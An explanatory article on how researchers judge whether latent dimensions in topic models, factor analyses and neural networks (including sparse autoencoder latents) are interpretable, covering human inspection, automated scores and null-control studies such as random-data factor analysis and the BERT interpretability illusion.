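# Human judgement and quantitative scores as evidence that latent dimensions are interpretable

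## Latent dimensions and what counts as interpreting one

A latent dimension, or latent, is an internal variable that a statistical model or neural network learns from data and that nobody named in advance. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain the correlations among many test scores with a few unobserved factors, produces latents. So do topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents, and the neural networks behind image recognition and chatbots. Fitting any of these models produces numbers, and somebody then has to work out what the numbers stand for, if they stand for anything a person would recognise.

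People rely on what latent dimensions are taken to mean when they browse archives by topic. They also hope to monitor a language model by watching a particular latent, or to change the model's behaviour by changing the latent's value. Evidence that a latent means what its name suggests comes mostly from inspection, in which a person looks at examples of it, or from a score that a researcher computes. How much either shows depends on what "interpretable" means.

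### What a reader sees of a latent

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted such models to 8,447 New York Times articles. One topic's most probable words were "computer", "technology", "system", "service", "site", "phone", "internet" and "machine". Another's included "play", "film", "movie", "theater" and similar words. Readers normally see only these lists of top words. The vocabulary had 8,269 words, so a list of eight leaves out nearly every word in the distribution.

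A neuron is one unit in a layer of a neural network. It computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, passes the sum through a simple function and outputs a number, its activation. A neuron has no word list, so researchers run a large set of images or texts through the network and show the reader the neuron's top-activating examples, which are the inputs that produced its highest activations. For some neurons these examples share an obvious theme, but for others they do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic.

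One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and gives each concept its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the combinations are the units worth reading, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write x for the activations of one layer on one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE's encoder turns x into a longer list of latents fᵢ(x), most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

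x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is a fixed direction belonging to latent i, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the latents. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they examined most closely.

One of those latents responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25% of those where the latent was barely active. A reader who looks only at top-activating examples would miss these weak activations, where most of the tokens are not Arabic script.

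Neurons are still worth studying alongside SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as SAE latents do.

### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls a latent interpretable may be making any of these claims:

- The naming claim: a person who looks at the latent's top words or top-activating examples can name a theme in them.
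- The prediction claim: the name predicts the latent's activation on new inputs.
- The role claim: the name describes what the latent does in the model's computation.

An invented example shows how the naming claim can hold while the prediction claim fails. A latent responds to the word "until" in instructions ("knead until smooth"). Bread recipes happen to supply the strongest cases, so all twenty of its top-activating examples come from them, and any reader would name it "baking". In a test on 200 new passages, half of them about baking, the latent is active on 20 of the 100 baking passages and on 30 of the others, which include furniture manuals and first-aid leaflets. Someone using the name to predict activation would be wrong about 80 of the baking passages and would miss 30 of the 50 passages where the latent is active. The original twenty examples do share the baking theme, but they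 also share other features, and only inputs that contain some of these features without the others can show which one the latent responds to.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran a test of this kind on 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-4, a later model, had written the names, and the researchers chose only names that already had high automated scores. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test items that its name covered, and the name covered 50% of the items on which the neuron was active. The neuron called "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one test sentence but not to Thursday in another. A neuron named for colour words did not respond to magenta. These figures do not measure how often human-written names fail, but they show how poorly a plausible name can match a neuron's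 behaviour.

A latent can be interpretable even if the name proposed for it is wrong. The name "the word 'until' in instructions" would have passed the test that "baking" failed. Something similar may have happened with an often-cited neuron in an image model that fires (takes a high value) on the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, which seem unrelated. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires on cats' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The prediction claim is therefore about a latent together with a particular name, and it may fail only because nobody has yet thought of the right name.

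The prediction claim can also hold while the role claim fails. Suppose a second invented SAE latent, named "metals", is active on new text in 98 of 100 sentences that mention a metal and in 1 of 100 that do not. But nothing later in the model depends on it, since the model handles metals through some other combination of neurons. When researchers set the latent to zero while the model completes "The chemical symbol for iron is", the probability of "Fe" does not change. When they set it high in a sentence about cheese, the model's continuation does not mention metals.

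SAE training uses a layer's activations but ignores their effect on the model's output, so, as Bricken and colleagues noted, a latent could in theory reflect structure in the data that has no relevance to the network's function. To check the Arabic-script latent, they subtracted its contribution and ran the rest of the model. The model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, as the latent's name would suggest. A close match between the latent's direction dᵢ and a direction that researchers already know can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that such a match does not show whether the latent fires on a given input, because the encoder determines when it fires.

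Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a real latent that resembles the invented one and is active on the word "primary". For each latent, they listed the tokens that its direction most favours in the output and computed two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in the list. The output score measures how much the model's probability for the listed tokens rises when researchers turn the latent up. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while a latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81. Turning the "primary" latent up very far made the model write "school" again and again, as if the previous word had been "primary". This suggests that the latent carries information about the word just read. The name "primary" is wrong only as a description of what the model is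 about to write. In samples of 100 latents per layer from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, few latents scored high on both measures.

Other latents respond to one concept in the input and promote a different one in the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war in the output, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A name based on its top-activating examples would omit war.

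One might hope to settle the role claim by collecting more observations of when a latent is active and what the model then does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that in general this is not enough. Let F(x) be the model's output for activations x, and suppose that the activations in the data vary only in certain directions. Pick a direction ζ at right angles to all of these, pick one observed activation x₁, and define a second function:

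G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F and G agree there. They disagree if an intervention moves x along ζ, and the disagreement can be arbitrarily large because ζ can be arbitrarily long. The same observations therefore fit both a model in which the intervention has a large effect and one in which it has none. The argument applies only when the intervention leaves the range of variation in the data. In the paper's own tests, which had at most eleven prompts in a group, nearly all of the typical edit lay outside that range.

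Guo and colleagues illustrate the point with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top latent in a statistical ranking to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd latent to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after their main analysis, so it shows that a lower-ranked latent can have a larger effect than the top-ranked one, but not how often this happens. Researchers with access to a network's weights can go beyond observation by computing how the output responds to small changes in x, or by carrying out the intervention.

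Interventions have weaknesses too. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn that an edit can change the output through a pathway the model does not otherwise use, and that a redundant pathway can hide the effect of removing a latent the model does use. Their grading of evidence largely matches the three claims. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence even for a description of the latent, while correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples are moderate evidence. The latent's role in the mechanism needs separate tests.

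It is easier to tell what a latent does in a topic model, because no experiment is needed. A topic enters the model's prediction by a known formula: the probability of a word in a document is the sum, over topics, of the topic's share of the document times the word's probability under the topic. However, a name based on eight words may still not fit the rest of the topic's distribution.

### Who judges, and in what form

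Evidence that a latent is interpretable differs in whether a person or a procedure assesses the latent, and in whether the result is recorded in words or as a number, which gives four combinations. Discussions of this evidence often merge the two distinctions into a single contrast between qualitative and quantitative methods. Factor analysis, for example, is highly quantitative, but naming the factors still takes a qualitative judgement, as Jankowicz (2018) observes in *Qualitative Methods, Quantitative Methods*.

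| | Verdict in words | Verdict as a number |
|---|---|---|
| **A person judges** | Free inspection: a reader looks at examples and writes down a theme, if there is one | Word intrusion: the share of people who spot a word that does not belong among a topic's top words |
| **A procedure judges** | An explanation of a latent that a language model writes from examples | Coherence metrics: how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference collection. Autointerpretability scores: how well a language model can use an explanation to predict activation |

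Word intrusion produces a quantitative score, but that score is computed from people's judgements about meaning. Autointerpretability scoring involves no human judge, but a language model usually writes the explanation being scored after reading top-activating examples, much as a person would. Researchers who distrust inspection because readers see only the strongest examples have the same reason to check how the explanation was produced.

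Numbers are easier to average and compare than sentences, but they do not by themselves support a more demanding claim. Free inspection, word intrusion and coherence metrics usually rely on top words or top examples, so they mainly provide evidence about the naming claim. Autointerpretability scores provide evidence about the prediction claim to the extent that the test inputs are new and varied. None of the four methods intervenes in the model, so none directly tests the role claim.

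### Reliability, validity and faithfulness

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should not matter, such as with a different reader or a fresh sample of examples. Its validity is how well it tracks the property it is said to measure. Suppose fifty people inspect the invented recipe latent and all write "baking". Their agreement is good evidence for the naming claim, but it is not evidence that "baking" predicts activation, and agreement from more readers would not change that. Validity therefore depends on what the measurement is used for. Poor reliability is a problem for every use, because names that change from reader to reader cannot all be tracking the same property.

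An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computes, as opposed to what a reader finds sensible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call a description faithful when it captures the inputs that activate a latent, while Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for computations the original model uses. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the claims, because under the wider one "metals" would count as a faithful description of a latent that activates on metals but has no effect on the model. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. When they intervened on the neurons in their study, they found no evidence that these neurons played a causal part in how the model handled the concepts the neurons were named for.

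A likelihood ratio measures how far inspection or a score should move a researcher's confidence in the naming claim, the prediction claim or the role claim. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers find a theme in 90% of the latents whose names predict activation and in 60% of those whose names do not. The ratio is 1.5, so finding a theme should raise a researcher's confidence in the prediction claim from 50% to only 60%. If readers found themes in just 5% of the latents whose names fail to predict activation, finding one should raise that confidence from 50% to about 95%. A researcher cannot tell which of these situations applies by looking harder at one latent's top examples.

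## The case for looking at examples directly

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have often trusted their own reading of examples more than any score. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement of interpretability. They had wanted a measure for SAEs like falling error on new data, which usually shows that a method is working elsewhere in machine learning. They first tried the total amount of information in the SAE and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked to them. They settled on a mixture of checks, with manual inspection listed first.

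### From browsing to a blind rubric

Inspecting examples directly is a practice older than deep learning. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) traces the use of top-activating examples to the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel, who used a similar method in 1959 to show that particular neurons in the brain have specialised functions.

The least structured way to look at examples is to read a page about a latent. The interface that Bricken and colleagues published with their study shows passages at several levels of activation, the tokens that the latent makes more likely in the output, and how removing the latent changes the model's predictions. Readers can sort the latents at random to avoid seeing only the clearest ones. A second view shows every latent that is active on a given text.

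Browsing examples can reveal things that a score for one latent would miss. In a random sample, the Arabic-script latent from the previous section failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A score that compares the latent's activations with its name would count five errors. But another latent specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places, so the SAE had spread Arabic script over several latents. First impressions could also be too pessimistic, since the team sometimes made sense of a latent only after a longer look.

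To compare SAE latents with neurons more strictly, the team had one of its members, Adam Jermyn, score both on a rubric without knowing which was which. So that he would not see only the strongest activations, the team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit from all the intervals and from the output tokens that the unit promotes. He then scored intervals separately on these items:

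- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the promoted output tokens fit it (0–3)
- whether promoted tokens that did not fit were clearly separate, in the size of the effect, from those that did (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0–3)

The maximum is 14, because the single point is available only when the promoted tokens do not all fit.

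Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median latent interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form even a hypothesis about it. Intervals with higher activations fitted the interpretations better.

A gap between 12 and 0 is too wide for the details of the rubric to explain, but the study had only one rater, an author who helped write the rubric. Nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed. The team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active. Jermyn saw all the intervals before he settled on an interpretation, so the scores measure how well it fitted examples he had already read, which is weaker evidence than the prediction claim requires.

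The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered one layer of a very small model, and a disputed 2026 audit reopened the question of how readable neurons are.

### Olah and Jermyn's argument

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Jermyn and Chris Olah, a colleague at Anthropic, explain the reasoning behind this reliance on reading. They argue that in a young field qualitative results deserve the same standing as quantitative ones. Biologists, for example, had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. Olah and Jermyn also argue that researchers should keep returning to qualitative results to avoid fooling themselves.

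Their first premise is that a summary statistic leaves out most of the data. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In each, x has a mean of 9, y has a mean of 7.5 and the correlation between them is about 0.82, so nobody could tell the datasets apart from these statistics. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around a sloping line, another is a smooth curve, and a third is a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, every point but one has the same x value.

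Suppose that two SAEs both average 0.5 on some interpretability score. Every latent in the first scores 0.5, while half the latents in the second score 1 and the rest score 0. A researcher who wants a few dependable latents to monitor should prefer the second SAE, but can't tell the two apart from their averages.

This premise favours reading over measurement less than it may seem to, because a histogram of the scores would distinguish the two SAEs without anyone reading an example. A list of twenty top-activating examples is also a drastic summary of a latent's behaviour over millions of tokens. The premise better supports looking at the data in more than one form before trusting any summary of it.

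The next premise is that a single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses but gives little help in thinking of a new one. Physicists can use a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against a named rival theory because they can work out a quantity that should differ between the two. A nineteenth-century physicist who wondered what powers the Sun could not have designed such a test, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn believe that interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they still debate whether "features" are the right units to look for.

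Reading examples may not give an observer the concept needed to interpret a dimension. The online essay *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. An observer who does not know the concept of entropy decides that the quantity must be polysemantic.

Sharkey disputes that the field is so immature. He thinks it inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. He grants that whether the field is immature depends on which parent field one has in mind. Even if he is right, his objection does little to weaken the case for caution about metrics, because the methods he lists do not include a trusted measure of whether a unit is interpretable, and he thinks computational neuroscience has itself made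 limited progress.

The remaining premise is about validity. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to a property of interest, and then measure it with great rigour. They compare this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo-cult science, which has the form of research without the substance. Error bars can show that a measurement is reliable, but they can't show that the metric tracks the property, which is the weak point in such papers.

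They also explain why researchers use such metrics anyway. A line plot needs only one number for each point, whereas presenting thousands of examples takes custom software. A standard plot is also easy to defend, because other scientists accept it as science even when nobody yet knows the pitfalls of the statistic it shows. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a more recent forum discussion, contains a related complaint that if researchers must beat simpler methods on practical benchmarks, the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding.

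### The tanh penalty

Olah and Jermyn's example of a misleading metric comes from their own team. The usual penalty on the total size of the latents, called an L1 penalty, also makes strong activations too small, a bias that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call shrinkage. In the simplest case, a single latent would need the value a to rebuild the layer's activations perfectly. Training instead picks the value f that minimises

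(a − f)² + λf

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so an active latent is always too low by λ/2.

In February 2024 the team described an attempted remedy in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes. It replaced the L1 penalty on each latent with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The function tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. For a small activation f, the penalty is therefore close to Af, the same as an L1 penalty of strength A. For large f, the penalty levels off at A/B, so it barely grows as f increases further and does little to shrink large activations during training.

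The team judged the result on two statistics, L0 and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower value means a sparser description. Loss recovered is the share of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real activations. Loss recovered was 79% in the main SAE of the 2023 study. The tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin.

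Then the researchers read the latents and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to latents that were active far too often, the most frequent of them on more than 10% of tokens. L0 cannot reveal such latents, because it only adds up how often each one is active. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, then

L0 = Σᵢ pᵢ

and very different sets of frequencies can have the same sum. In a later comparison of SAE designs, Anthropic reported two SAEs with L0 values of 37 and 38. The first had 4,998 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, and the second had 360.

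The researchers varied both constants in the tanh penalty and made small changes to the SAE's architecture, but the frequent latents remained. They set the method aside.

They later changed their minds. The same comparison covered two other designs that reduce shrinkage, gated SAEs and TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents on each token. Team members scored 100 latents without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated the consistency of each latent's pattern from 1 to 5, and used a similar scale for its complexity, which ranged from a single token such as "(" to a theme such as "feelings of togetherness". The team hid the weakest activations because their pattern differed between designs and would have shown raters which design a latent came from. The rater in the 2023 study saw the whole range and may have had such clues. The scores showed no discernible difference between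 the designs.

The new designs also produced latents that were active very often. These were largely uninterpretable in an SAE with 100 latents active on each token, but seemed acceptable in one with 20. The researchers now suspected that they had judged the tanh penalty too harshly. In the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), they reported that tanh SAEs no longer had the problem, and that their frequent latents were about as interpretable as those of other designs. Their best guess was that other changes to training had fixed it, but they had not run experiments to find out which. By January 2025, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a tanh penalty was part of the team's standard method.

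The first reading probably revealed a fault in the team's SAEs that neither statistic had shown, which is good evidence for Olah and Jermyn's point about metrics. But reading did not show what had caused the fault, and the team's conclusion that the tanh penalty was no longer promising turned out to be wrong. The February note also reports no sample size, rubric or blinding for its judgement that the latents were harder to interpret.

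The team kept using statistics in the meantime. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, acknowledged that they had no gold standard for the quality of an SAE, but found the training loss a useful proxy. In August the team chose among new automated scores by checking which ones improved along with this loss. A score chosen this way may miss the same flaws that the loss misses. The team checked the scores against the loss only on standard SAEs, where it had good reason to trust the loss, and then applied the chosen scores to the other designs.

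### The signal of structure

Researchers who rely on reading examples need a way to tell a real finding from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so rich that it cannot have come from noise, the instrument or any other outside source. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. A lens flare can distort an image, but it cannot produce anything like the cells he drew. Another example is the pattern of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They compare the idea to a significance test with no hypothesis stated in advance.

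They add that such findings hold up even if the researcher cherry-picked them, since it does not matter how many dull objects Hooke looked at first. Whether this is right depends on how unlikely the pattern is to appear by accident. If the probability of that is p for a single look, the probability of seeing it at least once in N looks is at most Np. If p is one in a trillion, a thousand looks raise the chance to only one in a billion. But if p is one in a thousand, someone who looks at a thousand latents should expect to find one such accident.

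A pattern's complexity makes it unlikely to be an accident only when its other possible sources are simple, as random noise and lens flares are. For this reason, Olah and Jermyn want some further argument or experiment before trusting saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's output. Some methods produce striking maps that mostly copy the structure of the original image. A crisp outline of a dog in such a map is too complex to be noise, but it may come from the photograph and reveal little about the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) drew on saliency maps and studies of single neurons to argue more broadly that interpretability research relies too heavily on intuitions about individual examples, and that this had already led to some illusory progress.

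A list of top-activating examples has the same weakness as a saliency map. If 1% of the passages in a collection are about baking, the probability that twenty random passages are all about baking is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, so a list of twenty baking passages cannot be a coincidence. But the list doesn't show that the network has learned anything about baking. Passages with similar wording tend to produce similar activations, so even an arbitrary combination of neurons may pick out passages that have something in common.

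Bricken and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the two sources. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the overall distribution of weights, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Most readers would see a clear pattern in a list of passages where a latent is always active on the word "nature", yet a network that has learned nothing can produce such a list. Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

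A theme that goes beyond a single word is therefore better evidence of learned structure, though the researchers did not report how many latents they read or score them blind. A latent's effects on the output, which SAE training does not take into account, can be stronger evidence. One latent in the trained model is active on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, the notation for DNA, and it makes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC" more likely. In a model with shuffled weights, there would be no reason to expect the examples and the effects to match. Bricken and colleagues also found a similar latent in a second model trained from a different random start, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.92. This second result does less to rule out the text as the source, because both models were trained on the same text.

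Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research", and experiments in which readers found meaning in meaningless material support this. Their criterion gives only partial protection, since the person who noticed a pattern usually also decides whether anything else could have produced it. Bricken and colleagues published the latents from the shuffled model and invited readers to check for themselves, but those readers know which model the latents came from. A stricter test would mix latents from the trained and shuffled models and have people score them blind, as Jermyn did with latents and neurons.

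## When people find meaning that is not there

The simplest way to learn how often people see meaning that is not there is to show them material that has none. This is called a null control, and factor analysts had tried one by 1968.

### Nine factors from random numbers

*On the interpretation of factor analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) describes what looks like an ordinary study. Fifty employees rated their supervisors on 20 traits, and a factor analysis reduced the ratings to nine factors, which together accounted for 71% of the variance. Researchers name a factor after the traits with the largest loadings on it, where a loading is roughly the correlation between the trait and the factor. Armstrong and Soelberg named one factor "social leadership" because "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" had loadings between 0.55 and 0.72 on it. They named another "social distance"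 because "formal" had a loading of 0.84, "fair" −0.65 and "humble" −0.54. They found all nine factors easy to name, and could easily recall published studies that supported the factors.

The ratings attributed to employees were random numbers from a published table. Armstrong and Soelberg had assigned the trait names arbitrarily before the analysis, which they ran only once.

The factors came from chance correlations. Factor analysis groups traits that correlate, even if they correlate only by chance. With 50 raters, the correlation between two unrelated traits is typically about 0.14 away from zero. Twenty traits make 190 pairs, so nine or ten pairs should have a correlation above 0.28 or below -0.28.

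Armstrong and Soelberg kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, a common rule that gives little protection against this. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units where each trait contributes 1, so the 20 eigenvalues add up to 20. If the traits were unrelated and the number of raters unlimited, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1, and nine factors would account for 45% of the variance. In a small sample, chance pushes some eigenvalues above 1 and others below it. The rule then keeps about half of the factors, which account for well over 45% of the variance.

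Armstrong and Soelberg named factors whose traits had been grouped by chance. They called the first factor fascism. "Sensitive" and "democratic" had loadings of −0.72 on it, and "responsible" had a loading of 0.69. The name suits the first two loadings but fits the third only on a generous reading.

Three of the nine factors had only one trait with a loading above 0.5, so naming them meant little more than repeating the trait. The namers also knew that the numbers were random, so their study shows that a researcher can name random factors, but not how often one would do so without knowing they were random.

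Armstrong and Soelberg also surveyed 46 factor-analytic studies from six journals. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, and 21 of those reported no measure of validity either. The survey left out studies that replicated earlier factors, so it describes exploratory work. The results in several of the papers seemed no more impressive than those from the random numbers.

They proposed three remedies. The first is to split the sample, analyse each half and check whether the same factors appear in both. The second is to run the same analysis many times on random data of the same size and check whether the real data give fewer factors with higher loadings. The third is to write down the expected factors before looking at the data.

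The method in Horn's *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (1965) keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is at least as large as the corresponding one from random data. In a note for Psychometrika, Horn's former student John McArdle describes Horn's example, which used data on 297 people and 65 measures of ability. The usual rule gave 16 factors and Horn's method gave nine, so a researcher who followed the usual rule would have had seven more factors to name. Horn's method does not test whether the names given to the other nine are right.

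Predicting the factors in advance sounds like the strictest of the remedies, but it has a weakness that Horn discussed in *On subjectivity in factor analysis* (1967). As Armstrong and Soelberg summarise the problem, the analyst still has to make subjective decisions about the procedure. They list eight such decisions, including how many factors to extract and how to rotate them. Rotation shows how much freedom this leaves. Write Λ for the table of loadings. The part of the correlations that the factors explain is ΛΛᵀ. If T is any rotation, then TTᵀ is the identity matrix, and so

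(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The rotated loadings ΛT fit the data exactly as well as Λ, but they may suggest quite different names for the factors. An analyst who picks the rotation after seeing the data can rotate the factors towards the predicted pattern. A prediction is therefore better evidence if the analyst also fixes the rotation procedure in advance.

### One neuron, three themes

A trained language model, unlike a table of random numbers, has plenty of real structure. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that readers can see part of this structure and still misread what a neuron responds to. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, the researchers recorded 768 numbers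 from the final layer, one per neuron, which together summarise the sentence.

The top-activating examples for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of three datasets, but the themes had nothing obvious in common. In the Quora questions, the examples were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so a reader might well have named the neuron "song titles". In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were sentences that opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

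To see how general this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted whether each set shared a pattern. Some sets were the top-activating examples for a randomly chosen neuron, some were the top-activating examples for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 numbers), and the rest were sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

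| Sentences in the set | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The result for random sentences is somewhat reassuring, because annotators did not find patterns in everything. The patterns they did find also covered fewer sentences, about five of the ten compared with nearly seven for neurons. But a single annotator was less reliable than the 14% suggests, since annotators found a pattern in 19 of 58 individual readings of random sentences, or 33%.

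The result for random directions is more damaging. Random mixtures of neurons looked meaningful about as often as single neurons did, even though nobody expects such a mixture to stand for a concept. So a reader who finds a theme in a neuron's top examples has good evidence that the examples are not a random draw, but hardly any evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture.

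The samples were small, with as few as five neurons in one collection, and the researchers did the annotation themselves. They also differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns. A single direction could show several patterns, and one annotator found an average of 0.56 per direction while another found 1.6.

### Why a list of top examples misleads

Ten sentences out of the 164,246 Quora questions are about one in 16,000. A reader of top-activating examples therefore sees only the extreme tail of the neuron's activations, and only in one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to this narrow view combined with two facts about BERT.

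The four collections occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The top examples for a direction are the sentences furthest along it, so they come from a different region in each collection. BERT also places sentences with similar content close together. Sentences at the same edge of a region therefore tend to share a theme, whichever direction the researcher picked.

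Latitude works in a similar way. The ten northernmost houses in Norway might all belong to fishing families, and the ten northernmost in Italy to Alpine farmers. Both lists have a theme because neighbours resemble one another, but neither "fishing" nor "farming" describes latitude. Ranking houses along an arbitrary direction on the map would produce lists with equally clear themes.

To test this account, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for directions in which annotators saw a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for those in which they saw none (0.010). The researchers concluded that the patterns come mostly from local resemblance. The difference supports a link, but both overlaps are small. The measure alone also does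 not show whether neighbours are alike because they form a local cluster or because a concept grows stronger along the direction.

A few odd sentences also contributed to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest took up 48% of all the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%.

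Some directions in BERT did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. By chance, a word's frequency should rise or fall steadily across the five groups for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It did so for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections at once. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but fewer than one in ten of the trends found in any one collection held in all of them.

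Top examples can hide a stable meaning as well as suggest a false one. The researchers imagine a direction that combines ten real concepts, in a collection where every sentence expresses only one of them. Each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. Sampling evenly across a latent's activations, as Jermyn did in the blind comparison of SAE latents with neurons, avoids judging a latent only by its strongest activations, but it doesn't test whether the interpretation holds on other datasets. It is uncertain how far the BERT figures apply to SAE latents, because they describe sentence embeddings in the last layer of an early model. A more informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same illusion there.

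### Explanations of a scrambled network

Image researchers had a similar problem with saliency maps. A map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of their checks. In one, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change markedly as the learning disappears. In the other, they trained a network on images with randomly assigned labels, so it could not learn from them what a bird or a digit looks like. That network's maps should not highlight the parts of an image that identify the true class.

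Some of the methods produced much the same maps regardless of the model and the labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many gave a sensible-looking map for a handwritten 0 even when the network was trained on random labels and did no better than chance.

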